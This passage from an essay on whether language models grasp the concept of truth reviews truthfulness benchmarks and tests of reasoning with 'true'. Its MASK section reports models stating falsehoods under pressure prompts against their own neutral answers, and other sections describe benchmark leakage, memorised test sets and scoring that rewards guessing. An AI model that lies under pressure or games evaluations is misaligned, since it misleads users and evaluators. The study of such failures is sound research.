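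It may seem wrong to say that a model with some of the relevant abilities has the concept of truth to some degree. A child who knows how the pieces move but has never heard of checkmate has learned part of chess, but it is not clear that she can play chess to some degree. The clock with the radio signal checks its announcements against that signal, and we don't want to say it has even a small part of the concept. Anyone who thinks the concept comes in degrees needs to say which abilities matter most, and the philosophers in the previous section would not agree on a list.

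Still, this answer fits what we know about how such systems learn, and it makes the clearest predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. At first the model memorised the answers, so it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method and lost the memorised answers. It got every training sum right both before and after the change, so its accuracy on those sums could not show which method it was using.

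A model that uses "true" correctly could rely on one general ability or on many separate habits. One test is to change a single internal state and see what else changes. If the model then stopped inferring *p* from "it is true that *p*", withdrawing refuted claims, and distinguishing lucky guesses from justified ones, a single mechanism would probably support all three abilities, as the concept of truth does in people. If the model lost only one of them, they would be separate habits.

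## What truthfulness benchmarks measure

Davidson's principle of charity requires counting how many of a language model's claims are true. Researchers do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A benchmark score measures how often a model's outputs are true less directly than it seems to, partly because people have to write the answer key and partly because the score depends heavily on how the benchmark grades "I don't know".

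### Questions with popular wrong answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The web contains plenty of text about seven years of bad luck, so a model that predicts web text well may give that answer. The paper calls this an imitative falsehood, a false statement that the training text makes likely.

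Models also make mistakes that nothing in their training text favours. GPT-3, for example, gave 1241 × 123 as 14,812, when the answer is 152,643. A model that predicted the text better would be less likely to make this mistake, but more likely to say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because people often write that.

Lin and colleagues designed the questions to target GPT-3. They drafted questions, put each to the model several times, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. We therefore can't infer from a low score how often GPT-3 produced falsehoods in ordinary use, where questions aren't filtered this way.

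Larger models did worse, as the idea of imitative falsehoods predicts. The smallest of four versions of GPT-3 answered 37 per cent of the questions truthfully, and the largest only 20 per cent. On the mirror question, the smallest replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest gave the superstition. To check whether odd wording had caused the larger models' errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on these questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. These results are good evidence that the larger models were repeating popular mistakes.

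Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false, even though astrologers would accept it. They judge whether a claim is true by checking the things it is about, as the Correspondence platitude requires. A high score doesn't show that a model does the same.

### Credit for declining

Lin and colleagues also count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know", "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks all qualify. They accept that a model could be perfectly truthful by answering "No comment" every time. They count a refusal as truthful even when the model in some sense knows the answer, because it would be hard to establish what a model knows.

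The definition is reasonable, since someone who keeps quiet has said nothing false. But it makes a high score very easy to get, so the benchmark scores informativeness separately. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) reproduces instructions for raters in which "They grow" is an example of an informative but false answer to one question, and "I have no comment" is an example of a truthful but uninformative answer.

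Suppose three systems take a test of 100 questions. The guesser answers every question and gets 60 right. The decliner replies "I don't know" to everything, which the talking clock could do with one new recording. The copier looks up each answer in a stored table of the 100 questions and their correct answers. The guesser is truthful on 60 questions, and the other two are truthful on all 100. If only answers that are both true and informative count, the guesser still scores 60 and the copier 100, but the decliner scores 0.

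GPT-3's results show how much a model can raise its truthfulness score by declining to answer. With its standard instructions, the largest version answered 20.4 per cent of the questions truthfully, and 18.2 per cent both truthfully and informatively. With instructions that encouraged it to be truthful, these figures rose to 58.1 and 21.4 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement in truthfulness came from truthful but uninformative answers, which rose from about 2 per cent to about 37 per cent of the total. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model almost 3,000 times smaller, was truthful on 58.0 per cent of the questions, but only 8 per cent of its answers were both truthful and informative.

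The human comparison scores come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes per question. Of these answers, 94 per cent were truthful, and 87 per cent were both truthful and informative.

### The answer key

Lin and colleagues scored the answers themselves and then trained a model, GPT-judge, to predict their verdicts. Its verdicts matched theirs on 90 to 96 per cent of answers from most of the models they tested, but it was less reliable on long or qualified answers. For example, it marked as false the human participant's correct explanation of why astronauts float on the International Space Station.

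Lin and colleagues also gave an outside researcher 100 of the questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and asked which was true. The researcher disagreed with the key on 7 per cent, though they suspect that some of these were the researcher's mistakes. Other entries are hard for anyone to check. For example, the key counts "Yes, I am" as a false answer when a language model is asked "Are you conscious?" Most people would probably agree, but they couldn't look it up.

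Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If the key is wrong about 7 questions in 100, a model that answers every question correctly will score 93, and a model that has learned the key will score 100. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that TruthfulQA contains incorrect reference answers. It also describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to tell good models apart, and attributes this to TruthfulQA questions being included in training data.

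### Passing without reading the question

Many researchers use a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because it is easier to score. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6 per cent on it with the questions hidden. The wrong options for a question are often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker can do well by picking the odd one out.

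*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the reply from the benchmark's creators, introduces a version with one true answer and one false one per question. It argues that models had probably not been using the trick. If the extra wrong options had been giving the answer away, removing them should have made the test harder, but nearly all models did better on the new pairs than on the old lists. However, a blind guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with the five or six on the old lists. A model that sometimes used the trick could still have done better on the pairs, so the comparison rules out only heavy use of it.

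The pairs also contain clues to which answer is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, such as its length and how much it hedges, without using the question. It identified true and false answers correctly 68.9 per cent of the time. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones, presumably because correcting a misconception often starts with "No".

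Systems trained on a benchmark's pairs of true and false answers learn to rely on superficial features that give away the true one. *Judging by the Cover* tested such systems on new questions where the false answers had those features. One built on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 27 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs raised this to 45 per cent. The ranking of 14 models hardly changed between the full set and the cleaned one, though, so these features probably didn't determine which models ranked highest.

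The copier is also plausible, since at least one model appears to have memorised much of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models trained only to predict text) by letting them keep writing after they had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, none of which appeared in its input. It reproduced 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a test of knowledge and common sense. It scored 98.6 per cent on that test, or 14.2 per cent when every question it had reproduced was counted as wrong.

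The lower figure underestimates what the model can do, because the model might have answered some of those questions without having seen them. A comparable model from DeepSeek reproduced no OpenBookQA questions. But the method detects only word-for-word recitation, so it would miss a model that had learned the answers but couldn't recite the questions. TruthfulQA was not among the 20 benchmarks in the study.

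### Short facts

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, avoids disputes about the answer key by asking short questions with a single indisputable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4. Each response is graded as correct, incorrect or "not attempted", so a model can no longer succeed by declining to answer. The ideal model answers as many questions as it can and declines those it isn't confident about.

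A benchmark's answer key can contain errors even when every question has an indisputable answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect labels, repeated questions and a skewed choice of topics in SimpleQA, and produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of its attempts that are correct. F1 is low if either share is low. For *N* questions, *A* attempts and *C* correct answers, it equals 2*C*/(*N* + *A*).

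The guesser attempts all 100 questions and gets 60 right, so its F1 is 120/200, or 0.60. If it could recognise 30 of the 40 questions it gets wrong and declined to answer them, it would make 70 attempts and its F1 would rise to 120/170, or about 0.71. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model of that name, describes abstention under this score as "neither free nor fatal". The best model Haas and colleagues tested in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100.

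*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that gives a point for a right answer, deducts a point for a wrong one and gives zero for declining. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a program built on a language model wrote the benchmark's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. One asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly. With this scoring, the guesser gets 20, the decliner 0 and the copier 100.

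Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. The guesser's hallucination rate is 40 out of 40, or 100 per cent, even though most of its answers are right. The decliner's rate is zero. The copier has no hallucination rate because it has no incorrect responses to divide by.

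Other researchers define "hallucination" without direct reference to truth. Bang and colleagues define it as output inconsistent with the training data or the input. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it is not a hallucination under their definition. *Innovation* (2026) explains that one mathematical theory of hallucination goes further and defines a fact as anything that can appear in the source documents. Under that theory, a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it can produce statements absent from Wikipedia. Scores based on such definitions measure whether a model keeps to its sources, which is closer to tracking what the encyclopedia contains than to tracking what is true.

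### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers argue that training on text produces such errors and that the usual way of scoring models then preserves them.

The argument about training compares producing statements with classifying them. Suppose we use a base model to sort statements into valid ones and errors, by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. We try this on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

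error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid statements and of possible errors, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. The last two terms are usually small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and they argue that *δ* is small after training on text. So if the sorting goes wrong for 20 per cent of statements about birthdays, at least roughly 40 per cent of the birthdays that the model produces will be wrong.

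This holds even if the training text contains no errors, because birthdays follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. A model could avoid such errors by always saying "I don't know", but then it would predict text very poorly.

Later training could teach models to decline when unsure, but Kalai and colleagues think that right-or-wrong scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while declining earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore tend to outscore an otherwise identical model that declines, and developers who want good scores will prefer the guesser. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams.

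The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the causal claim is less certain. It assumes that developers shape their models around these scores, and models might also present guesses as fact for other reasons, for instance because human raters like confident answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing benchmarks. The test would state a threshold *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected value of answering is then

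*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60 per cent it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline, and at exactly 75 per cent it makes no difference. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring is the case where *t* = 0, and AA-Omniscience's scoring is the case where *t* = 0.5.

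The table applies each rule to the invented test. The cautious system is the guesser after it has learned to decline 30 of the questions it would have got wrong.

| Score out of 100 | Guesser (60 right, 40 wrong) | Cautious system (60 right, 10 wrong, 30 declined) | Decliner | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, as in TruthfulQA | 60 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Truthful and informative | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
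| Right or wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| F1, as in SimpleQA Verified | 60 | 71 | 0 | 100 |
| Right minus wrong, as in AA-Omniscience | 20 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Threshold rule with *t* = 0.75 | −60 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

### Scores in late 2026

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, so the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores.

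Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private, and across 86 models the average score on the private questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the public ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 came first for accuracy, with 68 per cent of questions right. Since its overall score was 46, it must have answered about 22 per cent wrongly, which is about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 per cent and an overall score of 54, which implies that it got about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong. An ordinary right-or-wrong test would therefore rank Fable 5.1 above Carbon. The threshold rule with *t* = 0.75 would give Carbon about 45 points and Fable 5.1 about 2, although neither model's instructions included that threshold.

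The same pattern appeared at the benchmark's launch, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model, while a small Anthropic model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28 per cent. Low rates need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. On a version of the leaderboard from before the questions changed, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined almost every question it didn't get right. It may be the closest of any released model to the decliner.

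### Statements under pressure

A wrong answer gets the same score whether it comes from ignorance or from dishonesty. *The MASK Benchmark* is designed to separate the two. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition known to be true or false, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4). The model receives a "pressure prompt" that gives it an incentive to state something false, such as a request for a press statement that would read better with another figure. The researchers also ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions.

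If a model gives consistent answers when asked neutrally, those answers count as its belief. Suppose the correct figure is 11.4 per cent. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally but writes 4 per cent in a press statement is accurate but has lied, while one that gives 4 per cent both times is inaccurate but honest. A second language model identifies the figure each response commits to, and the resulting verdicts matched human ones in 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150.

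Most models did much worse on honesty than on accuracy. Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but less honest (−0.60). These results are a strong reason not to treat a truthfulness score as a measure of honesty, although newer models may behave differently.

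A system that always declines to answer also does well on this benchmark. It gets a perfect honesty score because the benchmark records evasive replies separately and doesn't count them as lies.

The other failures are less clearly lies. The neutral answers are outputs too, like the press statement, so the test shows only that the model answers differently in different settings. The model may keep track of the poverty rate internally and depart from it under pressure. Or it may have two separate habits, one of answering plain questions as reference works do and one of writing press statements as press officers do. One category of examples has no neutral question. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the instructions in these cases privately give the model the true fact while encouraging it to mislead the user, so the "belief" is just a sentence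 in the prompt.

*The MASK Benchmark* offers some support for the first explanation. After GPT-4o responded to the pressure prompts, the researchers removed the pressure and asked whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time. We would expect this from a liar, since people who lie can usually admit it later. But a model that compared its earlier statement with its usual answer and reported a mismatch would give the same replies.

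### The copier's perfect score

The copier scores 100 in every row of the table. Any other scoring rule that uses only the answers to a fixed set of questions would have the same problem. Two systems that give the same answers get the same score, however they arrive at those answers, and a lookup table can hold the right answers to any such set. A score therefore measures how often a model's answers were true according to the key. That is information about the property of truth, but we can't conclude from it alone that the model has the concept.

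A model that does as well on private questions as on public ones is clearly doing more than copying, since no table could cover an endless supply of new questions. But like Nora's success with the cards, this is mostly evidence of what it knows or can work out. Asay could still argue that the model must have the concept of truth if its answers express thoughts, but we can't tell from the score whether they do.

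Tests that penalise wrong answers require a model to judge when it is likely to be right, but it can do this without the concept of truth. The best strategy under the threshold rule depends only on *p*, the probability of being right given the information the model has. Price's Mo'ans, who care about good grounds but not about being wrong, could follow that strategy perfectly. The scorer counts a well-grounded wrong answer as a failure, but a model can follow the strategy without regarding it as one. Someone who had only the concept of warrant would answer and decline exactly the same questions as someone who also had the concept of truth.

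A low score is no better as evidence that a model lacks the concept. The medieval astronomer would have failed a modern astronomy test, and a monk under a vow of silence would score zero on everything in the table except truthfulness, though both have the concept of truth. To test whether a model distinguishes truth from warrant, we have to ask about cases where a claim has one without the other, such as Ben's blind but correct guess of "heads". A benchmark of facts about the world doesn't need to include such cases.

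## Tests of how models use and reason with "true"

Researchers can use an answer key to check whether a model is right about mirrors or birthdays, but to test whether it follows the platitudes about truth, they have to compare its answers with one another. If a model says that the bridge is closed and then denies that this is true, it has made a mistake whether or not the bridge is closed.

### The same claim with and without "true"

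The obvious way to test the equivalence schema is to have a model judge many statements twice, once as written and once with "it is true that" in front, and count how often the two verdicts match. Nobody seems to have published exactly this test, though several experiments come close.

*TruthEval* (2024) puts each statement in five prompts, including "Is this true?", "Is this true in the real world?" and a remark that the user believes the statement is false. The model often contradicted itself. In one case, the user called a statement false, and the model replied "You are right" but then agreed with the statement. All five prompts mention truth or falsehood, however, so none of them shows how the model judges the claim by itself.

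*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that includes questions of the form "*p*. Is it true that *p*?" These questions are not trivial, because the first *p* is the user's claim, which the model need not accept. If the claim is false, the correct answer is no, and the model needs factual knowledge to get it right.

The nearest thing to a direct test covers reasoning with words such as "probably". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) wrote 14,320 questions based on thirteen patterns of inference. A typical question says that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asks whether it is true that he might be. Other versions ask directly whether he might be there, or ask whether that conclusion is correct or follows. A model that reasons in line with the schema should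 give the same answer to the direct question and the "true" question.

Most of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" regardless of the inference. Hasan and colleagues therefore measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where the right answer was "yes" and questions where it was "no", and used the lower figure as its score, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero. Only nine models beat chance, and the form of the question affected the answers. The models did badly, but this is hard to attribute to the word "true" in particular, because a habit of saying "yes" would distort any comparison between two questions. Most of the models were open (anyone can download them), with a few closed frontier models for comparison.

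A mismatch can also occur because a model answers too soon. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) gave models a problem with a proposed answer and asked for "true" or "false". The models tended to choose one before solving the problem, so the study added an instruction to solve it first.

### Claims and their negations

A model that accepts *p* should reject not-*p*. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama-2 70B failed to do this when it answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?"

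An ambiguity in English partly explains this example. "Is an albatross not an organism?" can suggest that it is one, so "yes" is a natural reply. Hasan and colleagues raise the same worry about their own questions. They found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, and the choice between "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" made a large difference. Asking whether the statement "An albatross is not an organism" is true would be a cleaner test.

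KaBLE's scores allow a rough estimate of how often a model accepts both a true statement and its false counterpart, because the benchmark's false statements are altered versions of its true ones. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, reports that GPT-3.5 recognised nearly 90 per cent of the true statements but fewer than half of the false ones. If it accepted every false statement it failed to recognise, it accepted both statements in roughly 40 per cent of the pairs or more. The true figure may be lower, because KaBLE also offers "undeterminable" as an answer. OpenAI's later model o1 recognised 98.2 per cent of the false statements, so it accepted both statements in at most 1.8 per cent of the pairs.

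That is a big improvement, but a model that knows nearly all the facts will be consistent in this way just by judging each statement correctly. Negation is a better test where the model is ignorant or mistaken, because it then can't rely on knowing the facts to keep its judgments consistent.

Recent models still have trouble with negation when they produce answers instead of judging them. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on pairs of prompts that differed by a negation. To take an invented example, a model that names the robin as a bird that flies should name something else as a bird that doesn't. The models changed their answers only 28.9 to 62.6 per cent of the time, though when they did, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind. Repeating an answer is not quite the same as accepting both *p*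 and not-*p*, because the models weren't asked to judge either claim and some of the repetition came from a preference for particular answers.

The consistency can also come from an outside program. The survey describes BeliefBank, a system from 2021 that stores a model's answers and uses a solver to flip those that conflict with others. The solver would do the same to any list of yes-or-no answers, even one produced by tossing coins, so the resulting consistency is not evidence that the model has the concept of truth.

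### Model A and model B

Suppose two models judge the same 1,000 statements, first plainly and then with "it is true that" in front, and answer yes or no each time. Model A is right about 95 per cent of the plain statements but gives the same answer to both versions of only 80 per cent. Model B is right about 60 per cent of the plain statements and gives the same answer to both versions of 99 per cent. Model A's accuracy on the prefixed statements must therefore be between about 75 and 85 per cent, and Model B's between about 59 and 61 per cent.

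| Number of statements out of 1,000 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right about "*p*" | 950 | 600 |
| Same verdict on "it is true that *p*" | 800 | 990 |
| Right about "it is true that *p*" | 750 to 850 | 590 to 610 |
| Right about "*p*", then wrong about "it is true that *p*" | 150 to 200 | 0 to 10 |
| Wrong both times | 0 to 50 | 390 to 400 |
| Matches to expect if the two verdicts were unrelated | 725 to 815 | about 520 |

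Model A changes its verdict on 200 statements when "it is true that" is added. It got only 50 of the plain statements wrong, so at least 150 of the changes are from a right answer to a wrong one. Not knowing the facts can't explain these mistakes, since the model had just given the right answer. Model B gets far more plain statements wrong, 400 in all, but it repeats at least 390 of those mistakes when the phrase is added.

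The last row shows how many matches accuracy alone would produce. Two verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong. If model B's verdicts were unrelated, the chance of a match would be about 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so accuracy alone doesn't explain its 990 matches. If model A judges 80 per cent of the statements with "true" correctly, its chance is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.77. Its 800 matches are close to what we would expect if it judged plain claims and claims about truth separately.

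Model A would score far higher than model B on a truthfulness benchmark, but model B does far better on the schema. Consistent error can therefore be better evidence than accuracy that a model has the concept of truth. The medieval astronomer was like model B, because he would have said both that the Sun goes round the Earth and that this is true.

Model B's result is still not very strong evidence, because a trivial program can do better. A program that outputs "yes" for everything gives matching verdicts on all 1,000 statements, though it fails on negations. Another deletes the words "it is true that" and evaluates what is left. It passes the schema test and may pass the negation test too, but it fails on blind endorsements such as "What Ana said is true", which it can't reduce to a plain claim.

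### "Everything she said is true"

Testing whether a model can reason from a general endorsement to a particular claim is therefore more revealing than testing the schema alone. No published experiment seems to test this ability by itself. The closest tests use puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

Suppose Ana says "Ben is a knave", and Ben says "Ana and I are both knights". If Ben is a knight, what he said is true, so Ana is a knight too. That makes her statement true, so Ben is a knave, which contradicts the supposition. Ben must therefore be a knave, which makes Ana's statement true and Ana a knight. The solver has to move back and forth between "what she said is true" and the statement itself, and can't avoid this by deleting "is true".

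*Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) reports that all the models tested had significant difficulty with such puzzles. The better models struggled mainly to work out what follows when a statement is *false*. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes a program that makes new puzzles and alters old ones, for instance by changing what a character says, reordering the statements or renaming the two roles. Models seemed to rely more on memory when a change affected the logic than when it affected only the wording. These results may not hold for current models.

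A wrong answer to one of these puzzles can also come from losing track of the suppositions, as many people who have the concept of truth do. An easier test would check only whether a model can use an endorsement of claims it hasn't yet seen. We could tell a model that everything Ana told the harbour master is true and that some of what Ben told him is not, and only then reveal that Ana said the ferry was late and Ben said the bridge was closed. A model that uses the endorsement should conclude that the ferry was late and leave open whether the bridge was closed. The test includes Ben's claim because a model that simply accepts whatever it reads would accept both.

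### Liar sentences and harmless circles

A model can call "This sentence is false" paradoxical without understanding much, since textbooks often do so. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) uses a harder test, with statements that refer to one another in a circle without creating a paradox. In one example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. If C were true, B would be false, which would make C false. So C is false, which makes B true and therefore A true. Only these values fit all three statements.

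Bae gave problems of this kind to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models could answer that the statement was true, that it was false, that the conditions did not determine its value, or that no assignment of values was consistent. The main comparison used 56 circular problems with exactly one solution. Each had a matching version in which fixed values replaced the references that closed the circle. This kept the solution the same but let a solver work it out step by step.

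The models got 72 per cent of the twins right, but only 32 per cent of the circular problems. They wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31 percentage points more often when there was a circle. They had some ability to recognise real paradoxes, answering "inconsistent" on 64 per cent of the circular problems with no solution, compared with 43 per cent of those with at least one.

A further version replaced statements that are true or false with switches that are on or off. The effect was about as large (32.1 points, against 29.9 with "true" and "false"), so the word "true" did not cause it. Another version restated each problem as a list of conditions with no statements about truth. The models did even worse on these, getting only 18 per cent right, but they called them inconsistent much less often. They seem to have treated a circle that they couldn't resolve as a sign of paradox.

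In a small set of ordinary sentences, one of the Qwen models gave the textbook answer every time to the liar and to "This sentence is true", which can consistently be either true or false. But it also answered "inconsistent" for sentences that claim to be both true and false, which are simply false because what they claim is impossible. The model could label the standard examples correctly without being able to tell a paradox from an ordinary contradiction.

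This is a reason to treat recognising the liar as only weak evidence that a model has the concept of truth. The mistakes about circles are not much evidence against it either, because many competent speakers of English would make them too. Success would be stronger evidence. *I am a Strange Dataset* (2024) found some sign of it, with GPT-4 doing better than chance at judging sentences that describe themselves, though these require skills such as counting words as well as a grasp of truth.

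### Fact, belief and knowledge

Most of KaBLE tests whether a model can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Suzgun and colleagues began with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half are true, according to sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half are versions with a detail changed to make them false. They put each sentence into thirteen templates, making 13,000 questions. Some templates ask whether the sentence is true. Others report a belief, held by the speaker or by a third person such as James or Mary, and ask about it, as in "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The rest concern knowledge, including what James knows about what Mary knows.

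The first version of the study, in 2024, covered 15 models, and the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, models released from May 2024 onwards correctly judged 91.1 per cent of true statements and 91.5 per cent of false ones.

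If a user says "I believe that *p*" and asks whether they believe it, the correct answer is yes, even if *p* is false. Dolan reports that GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when *p* was true but 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The models often corrected the user's mistake instead of answering the question.

The same models did much better with other people's beliefs. The newer ones correctly attributed false beliefs to people like James and Mary 95 per cent of the time, against 62.6 per cent for the user. A model that couldn't distinguish "she believes it" from "it is true" should fail in both cases, so that inability probably doesn't explain the lower score for the user. Small changes of wording also mattered. When the question was "Do I *really* believe that *p*?", Llama 3.3 70B's score on false beliefs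 dropped from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent, though "really" changes the question a little, since a person who asks whether she really believes something may be inviting doubt.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the task with ten open models, including several from the Qwen 3.5 family, and 18 ways of expressing an opinion. They measured how much more accurate the models were when the underlying claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 28 percentage points for "I believe" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14, meaning the models were more accurate when the claim was false.

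Nguyen and Salim think the models check the claim when they should be reporting the user's belief. The reversal for "doubt" fits this explanation well. Users should doubt false claims rather than believe them, so a model that answered as if asked what the user *should* think would deny that the user believes false claims and confirm that the user doubts them. This is roughly the pattern they found.

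They also tested the explanation by changing the instructions. For four verbs of belief, telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. The models could mostly tell what the user believed, but they tended to judge whether the belief was true when they hadn't been asked to. That is a fault in an assistant, but it is little evidence that the models lack the concept of truth.

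Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, and no one seems to have published a repeat of KaBLE on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether these models still show the gap.

KaBLE also bears on whether models treat "know" as implying truth. Nobody can know that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it isn't. Dolan reports that when a user claimed to know something false, models tried to verify the statement or rejected it without commenting on the word "know". They rarely pointed out that a false statement can't be known. Most people wouldn't point this out either. If Ben says he knows that Sydney is the capital, Ana will probably answer "It's Canberra", which implies that he doesn't know it. Suzgun and colleagues set no correct answer for these cases, so the evidence is the models' explanations rather than a score.

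The templates about James and Mary should be easier to score, because "James knows that Mary knows that *p*" implies *p*. Gemini 2 Flash did well on them and other models did not. Even when models answered correctly, they sometimes relied on the link between knowledge and truth in their explanations and sometimes dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. A model can ignore James and Mary because the sentences are about the real world, and it may already have learned whether *p* is true. Using invented facts would prevent this. For example, if a model is told that Ana knows the café is shut and Ben believes the library is shut, and it understands "know", it should conclude that the café is shut and leave open whether the library is.

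### Checking and retracting answers

The Norm of Belief platitude implies that a thinker who finds that a claim is false should give it up. In the simplest experiment, a model answers a question and then judges its answer. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) cites Kadavath et al. (2022) as an early case of directly telling a model to verify its own responses.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, used a broader version of this method with ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether the result had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.40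 on this test. They averaged 0.89 on a test where they gave an example of a concept and then judged whether the example fit the concept.

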